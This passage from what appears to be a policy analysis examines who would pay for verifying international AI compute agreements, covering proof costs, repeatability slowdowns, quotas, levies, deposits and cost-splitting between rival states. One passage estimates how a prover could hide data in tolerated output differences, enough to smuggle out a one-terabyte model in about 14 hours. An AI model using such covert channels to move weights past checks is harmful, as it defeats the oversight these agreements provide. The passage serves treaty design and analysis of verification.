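If proofs became 100 times cheaper, the prover could produce the same 430 a day for about $43,000 a year, which would save only 5% of the ceiling. The parties would probably do better to keep spending $4.3 million a year and get 43,000 proofs a day. For models with billions of parameters, k would fall from the hundreds or thousands to between about 1 and 80, close to the 10 that the budget assumes for re-execution. The parties could then replace much of the trusted cluster with proofs, and use proofs routinely for deployed models instead of only for sensitive requests. Proving a complete scan of the training data would take about 0.08% of the training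 compute instead of 8%.

The taps, storage and side-channel defences would still be needed, at a cost of $43 million a year, because proofs depend on trustworthy records and don't reveal undeclared work. Proving a whole training run would still be unaffordable, even at a k of 10. Recording the intermediate values already slows fine-tuning so much that it could become the main obstacle.

A 5% slowdown from exact repeatability would cost far more, at $425 million a year. That is five times the ceiling, and it would raise the total to 6% of the site's cost. The parties couldn't avoid this by making only a small part of the work repeatable, because the prover would know in advance which part the verifier could check.

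Verifiers could allow small differences between the original and the re-run, but a prover could use those differences to hide data in its outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits a second for 200,000 chips in the worst case. At the same rate per chip, a site with 800,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about 14 hours.

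For inference, Cankaya's experiments suggest that recording batch sizes avoids the slowdown, and the 1% budget depends heavily on that result holding at scale. Training is a bigger worry, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report slowdowns of 1.6% to 8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips, and assume the same range for a run the size of Llama 3.1. If half of the site's computing went to training, even a 1.6% slowdown would cost $68 million a year. The problem is worse for one common way of splitting a large model among chips, where the available repeatable settings lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between those chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to fix this.

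Every percentage point of slowdown across the site costs $85 million a year, about 20 times the budget for proofs. Research on repeatable training software would therefore do more to help meet a 1% ceiling than research on faster proofs. The slowdown counts as a cost of verification only if the agreement causes it, so a developer that already trains repeatably would add nothing to that cost.

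## Who would pay for verification compute

Verification has three costs that different parties could pay: equipment and staff at the prover's data centre, compute for the checks, and research to build tools that don't exist yet. The $85 million annual budget for a one-gigawatt data centre includes $68 million for equipment and staff and $17 million for the checks, including the reserve for investigations. It includes no money for research.

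### Charging the developer

In a financial audit, the company pays for a check that outsiders rely on. American law on AI is moving in the same direction. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reviews the new state laws. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. The auditors must be "financially independent" of the developers, which is hard to reconcile with the usual arrangement, in which the client hires and pays the auditor. California's SB 813 lets verification organisations earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to use one. Connecticut gives companies an incentive to take part in its pilot scheme by letting those that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

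The US federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary White House accord of 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The six companies that signed it would presumably pay their own auditors.

These audits suggest that developers and legislators accept the principle that developers should fund outside checks, though none of the audits involves checking computing records for a foreign government.

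A developer would pass some of the cost on to its customers, but perhaps not much at first. If demand already exceeds capacity, as Anthropic says it does, prices are probably close to the most that customers will pay, so shareholders would bear most of the cost.

Charging developers also gives them a reason to keep checks cheap. They choose the chips and software, which largely determine the overhead multiple (k), and they would have little reason to choose software that is easy to re-run if someone else paid for the re-runs.

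Having developers pay for audits fails if it also gives them control over the audits. Kalkar and colleagues describe developers that limited what evaluators could see and demanded results at very short notice. They propose that companies pay into a ring-fenced fund without choosing or influencing the evaluator, and that a protected reserve within the fund pay for a second panel to review disputed findings. That might work inside one country, but China would be unlikely to accept an audit of an American developer by an evaluator chosen by an American fund. Developers can pay to verify a treaty, but the rival state will want a say in who does the checking.

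### Each state pays for its own sites

A state could take responsibility for everything verification requires on its territory, then charge developers for it or fund it through taxes. The United States does both in other industries. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions the federal inspectors who work permanently at nuclear power plants and meat plants. Nuclear operators pay fees that cover most of their regulator's budget, while taxpayers fund ordinary meat inspection.

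Taxpayers might also have to compensate chip owners. The draft treaty would move clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 of these chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. Its commentary suggests that the United States could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, which requires compensation.

The published estimate for *AI 2040: Plan A* fits either this scheme or the previous one. It adds the price of verification hardware to the cost of each new data centre, so the builder would pay unless a government reimbursed them.

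The weakness of having the prover pay is that it decides how much to spend on being checked. Even an honest government might buy the cheapest taps that meet the treaty's wording, and a dishonest one could blame gaps in the record on a budget cut. The draft treaty's rule that chips must be shut down if the verifier can't adequately check them is a strong remedy, because the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre would much rather pay $85 million a year for verification than leave an $8.5 billion-a-year facility idle.

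### Charging the verifier

If the verifier pays nothing, it has no financial reason to stop asking for checks. Suppose that violations make up a share p of the records and that finding one is worth W to the verifier. Each check costs c, of which the verifier pays a share s. After n checks, the chance of having found nothing is about e^(−pn), so one more check is worth pW × e^(−pn). The verifier stops when that value falls to its own cost, sc, which gives

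n = (1/p) × ln(pW / (sc))

Each halving of the verifier's share adds ln(2)/p checks, or 693 if p is 0.1%. The number of checks grows without limit as the share approaches zero. But lowering the share from 100% to 1% adds only about 4,600 checks, so even a small charge would restrain a verifier that wanted only information.

A rival state may request checks partly to burden the prover, since each check occupies the prover's chips and staff and might expose a secret. If the verifier values that burden at more than its own share of the cost, it will keep requesting checks even when it expects to learn nothing.

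A verifier that pays the full price may instead buy too few checks, and a poor state might buy none. Checks also benefit the prover, which gains credibility, and other members, which learn whether the agreement is working, but the verifier has no reason to count those benefits. The prover could also make each check expensive by using unusual chips or software, knowing that its rival would pay.

Quotas like those in the missile treaties would limit both problems. For AI, the quota should probably be a number of items to check for each kind of work, with the prover paying for however much compute the checks take. If the quota were in chip-hours, the prover could shrink the sample by making each item harder to check. A single quota for all items wouldn't work either, because re-running a piece of a large training run takes far more compute than re-running a chatbot's answer.

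The verifier could buy extra checks above the quota and get its money back if those checks revealed a violation. This would discourage frivolous requests while still allowing serious investigations. But both sides would have a financial interest in how investigators classified each mismatch, so an independent panel would have to decide.

### Whose hardware the money buys

Mistrust limits these schemes because each side may insist on owning the machines it relies on. If the prover buys the checking cluster, the verifier has to worry that someone altered it before delivery. The prover, in turn, has to worry that taps supplied by the verifier are spying devices. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe security challenge for features built into chips, and they want both sides to vet any device that intercepts data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted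 Processors* tries to avoid the problem with taps that don't depend on a processor both sides trust.

A state can give another state money more easily than machines. The prover could reimburse the verifier for equipment bought from the verifier's own suppliers. But exact re-execution needs the same type of chip the prover used, and American export controls restrict sales of high-end AI chips to China. A Chinese verifier might have the money and still be unable to buy the chips. It would then have to accept machines from the state it was checking, use expensive emulation or negotiate an exemption.

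The parties could also buy more devices than they need and let each side take apart a random sample. If they dismantled one device for every one they installed, the hardware would cost twice as much. This would add little for edge taps, but it would add $27 million a year for the storage-link taps in the one-gigawatt budget, nearly a third of the ceiling.

Two rivals would save little by sharing a cluster. Re-execution is a tenth of that budget, so halving its cost would reduce the total by only 5%. Most states would probably pay that much to use their own machines. Sharing would save more in a larger agreement. If twenty members each spent $8.5 million a year on a cluster to check the same site, the total would be $170 million a year, twice the ceiling for the whole verification budget.

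### A shared body or neutral data centre

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose combining a data centre that all parties have verified and that can run private computations with special-purpose verification hardware in the monitored data centres. They expect some agreements to require "major investments" in such infrastructure. Members could fund the shared centre through dues. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, and no member could easily threaten to cut off a particular investigation by withholding payment.

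Checking how a shared body spent the money should be fairly easy. Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify agreements to pool resources, because international institutions usually give their members enough information to detect misuse. Dues could also help small sites, for which fixed costs such as guards are the greatest burden. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Small sites would then need monitoring too, and many of their owners might not be able to afford it.

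Under the draft treaty's funding clause, members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, and the Council would set each member's share. States outside the Council would contribute nothing to that budget. This makes joining cheap for them and reflects that most frontier computing is in the two countries that would pay.

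It also gives both countries a way to block verification. The Council adopts the budget by consensus, so either country could cut off the technical body's funding by refusing to agree. This would do less damage than in most treaties, because under the draft the United States and China are also expected to run parallel verification efforts, which they could continue at their own expense.

The clause still doesn't settle who would pay for compute. Re-running declared work, coordinated by the technical body, is one of the draft's verification methods, but the article on chip use doesn't specify whose chips would be used or who would pay for them. The version presented at a 2026 conference acknowledges that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but doesn't specify how those costs would be divided.

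### A levy on chips or training runs

A levy on chips would be fairly easy to collect because so few companies design and make them. According to the draft treaty's commentary, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Servers account for 60% of a data centre's yearly cost in Epoch AI's model, so a levy of about 1.7% on the price of servers would raise enough for a 1% verification budget. Data-centre owners would pay the levy first, and customers would probably pay part of it later.

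If construction slowed, a levy on chip purchases would raise less money, even though existing chips would still need checking. It would raise nothing from chips bought before the agreement. The governments that collected the levy could also delay handing it over, as some states now do with their dues to the nuclear and chemical inspectorates.

A levy on large training runs would put the cost on the activity that worries governments most, but it would penalise honest declarations. A developer could avoid it by stopping just below the threshold or splitting a run into parts. It could also hide the run, which is what the verifier is trying to prevent. Under a strict cap, a levy would also raise almost nothing. The draft treaty prohibits runs above 10^24 operations, so the runs that would have raised the most money wouldn't take place.

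### Making cheaters pay

The deposits in OVIG, the system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, can pay for audits as well as deter cheating. A provider that fails an audit must forfeit at least enough to cover the auditors' fee, so a provider caught cheating pays for the audit.

Su and colleagues estimated what a committee of five auditors would cost for a million-step run. The last two columns are calculated from their figures. The final one uses their cautious assumption that 0.5% of honest tasks would fail the audit by mistake.

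| Audited share | Cost of audit | Deposit | Audits that one lost deposit would fund | Average loss per honest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.24 | $2,436 | 1,964 | $12.18 |
| 5% | $6.20 | $493 | 80 | $2.47 |
| 10% | $12.40 | $256 | 21 | $1.28 |
| 15% | $18.60 | $181 | 10 | $0.90 |

The deposit in these tests equals the cost of the audit plus about $24 divided by the audited share. Auditing more therefore reduces the deposit only while audits are cheap. When the auditors checked single steps instead of intervals of 2,000 steps, auditing 15% cost $706 and required a deposit of $868, while auditing 10% required a deposit of $714.

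Deposits lost by cheaters can't be the only source of money for audits. At a 5% audit rate, they would cover the cost only if the committee caught a cheater in at least one task in 80. If the deterrent works, there will be hardly any cheaters, so someone else must pay. The settlement rules guarantee the committee its fee after a failed audit but don't specify who pays when no audit fails.

If auditors kept the money that honest providers lose to mistaken rejections, they would also profit from rejecting good work. At a 1% audit rate and a 0.5% error rate, honest providers would lose an average of $12.18 per task, nearly ten times what the audit costs. The real error rate may be much lower, but auditors shouldn't receive more than their fee.

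*opML* (2024), a proposal for checking machine learning on blockchains, describes a related problem called the verifier's dilemma. If nobody cheats, checking is a waste of money, but if nobody checks, cheating pays. Let C be the cost of a check, R the reward for catching a cheater and L the verifier's loss from a violation it misses. If the chance of cheating is q, checking is worth qR − C and not checking is worth −qL. The verifier is indifferent when

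q = C / (R + L)

If a check costs $6.20, catching a violation earns $493, and missing one costs nothing, q is 1.3%, or again about one task in 80. If violations were rarer than that, a verifier paid only by results would stop checking.

A missed violation could be disastrous for rival governments, so checking is worthwhile for them even when cheating is very unlikely. The incentive to check is weaker for the smaller members of a large coalition, because each may hope that someone else will do it.

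Funding routine checks separately avoids much of the problem. In *EigenAI* (2026), a system for verifying AI inference, customers' usage fees may fund small rewards for light audits, which can't impose penalties. Formal disputes go to a larger committee. If it finds a mismatch, the challengers and verifiers receive part of the operator's deposit.

An AI agreement could copy this division. Dues would fund routine sampling, and a violator would pay for the investigation that exposed it. Deposits from developers seem workable because a national regulator could hold them, but deposits from states are much less promising. If a state expected to gain $10 billion from cheating and had a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion to deter it. The parties would also need a bank that every party trusted to hold the money and to pay it out after a disputed finding.

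### Dividing a 1% bill between two states

Suppose state A has eight one-gigawatt data centres and state B has two. If each data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, A's computing costs $68 billion and B's costs $17 billion. A verification budget of 1% of the combined total is $850 million. If each state wants to check the same share of the other's work, B asks for four times as many checks as A.

| Rule | A pays | Share of A's computing cost | B pays | Share of B's computing cost |
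|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $425 million | 0.6% | $425 million | 2.5% |
| By fleet size | $680 million | 1% | $170 million | 1% |
| By checks requested | $170 million | 0.25% | $680 million | 4% |
| Equipment and staff at home, plus checks requested | $578 million | 0.85% | $272 million | 1.6% |

If the states split the whole bill by the number of checks each requested, B would pay at sixteen times A's rate because A has more to inspect. At fivefold yearly growth in compute, B, which is already behind, would lose about nine days and A about half a day.

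B would probably respond by checking less. Under the last rule, B would need $136 million a year to check A's work as thoroughly as A checked B's for $34 million. If the full amount gave B a 95% chance of finding a hidden run of a certain size, spending only $34 million would reduce that chance to 53%.

Splitting the cost in proportion to the size of each state's chip fleet is the best starting point, since it leaves the two states' relative positions unchanged and charges more to the state that creates more of the verification work. It gives each state only a weak reason to under-report its chips, because hiding a data centre to save 1% of its cost would make little sense unless the state already had another reason to hide it.

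A may object that it is paying 80% of the bill to be inspected by a weaker rival. B may reply that A's larger fleet is the greater danger. Equal shares might be easier to defend in A's legislature, but B could then reasonably ask for something in return, such as a larger quota of checks.

### Paying for research before there is a treaty

Research has to be paid for before the other two costs, and no treaty body exists yet to fund it. The draft treaty would put its technical body in charge of developing better verification tools, with members' support. But it gives states only 120 days after entry into force to register and consolidate their chips, and its commentary cites an estimate of two to five years for developing secure on-chip mechanisms. If research began only when the treaty took effect, those mechanisms would be years late, and governments would have to rely on inspectors and switched-off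 chips until then.

There doesn't seem to be a public figure for total spending on verification research. Baker and colleagues list funding as an open problem. They suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American military's research agency, could provide it, and that developers could support pilot projects through voluntary commitments. Much of the published work comes from nonprofit institutes and universities. Su and colleagues work in Guangzhou, Princeton and Illinois, so researchers in China and the United States can evidently develop verification tools together, at least for commercial uses.

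Developing verification hardware may cost little compared with running a verification system. The optimistic end of the UN Scientific Advisory Board's range is tens of millions of dollars. Either government in the two-state example could easily pay for a $50 million programme alone. That is about 6% of one year's bill in the example, or less than half a day of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

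Each state may prefer to wait for others to pay, because a successful tool would benefit everyone, including states that did not fund it. A state that paid would also have to persuade its rival that the tool had no hidden weakness. It would therefore make sense for that state to publish the designs and pay for testers chosen by the rival.

Developers have a commercial reason to fund some of the research. If an agreement required repeatable training, software that avoided the resulting slowdown would save them money. Building secure taps and trying to break them would not save developers money, so governments and philanthropists should probably concentrate their funding on that work.
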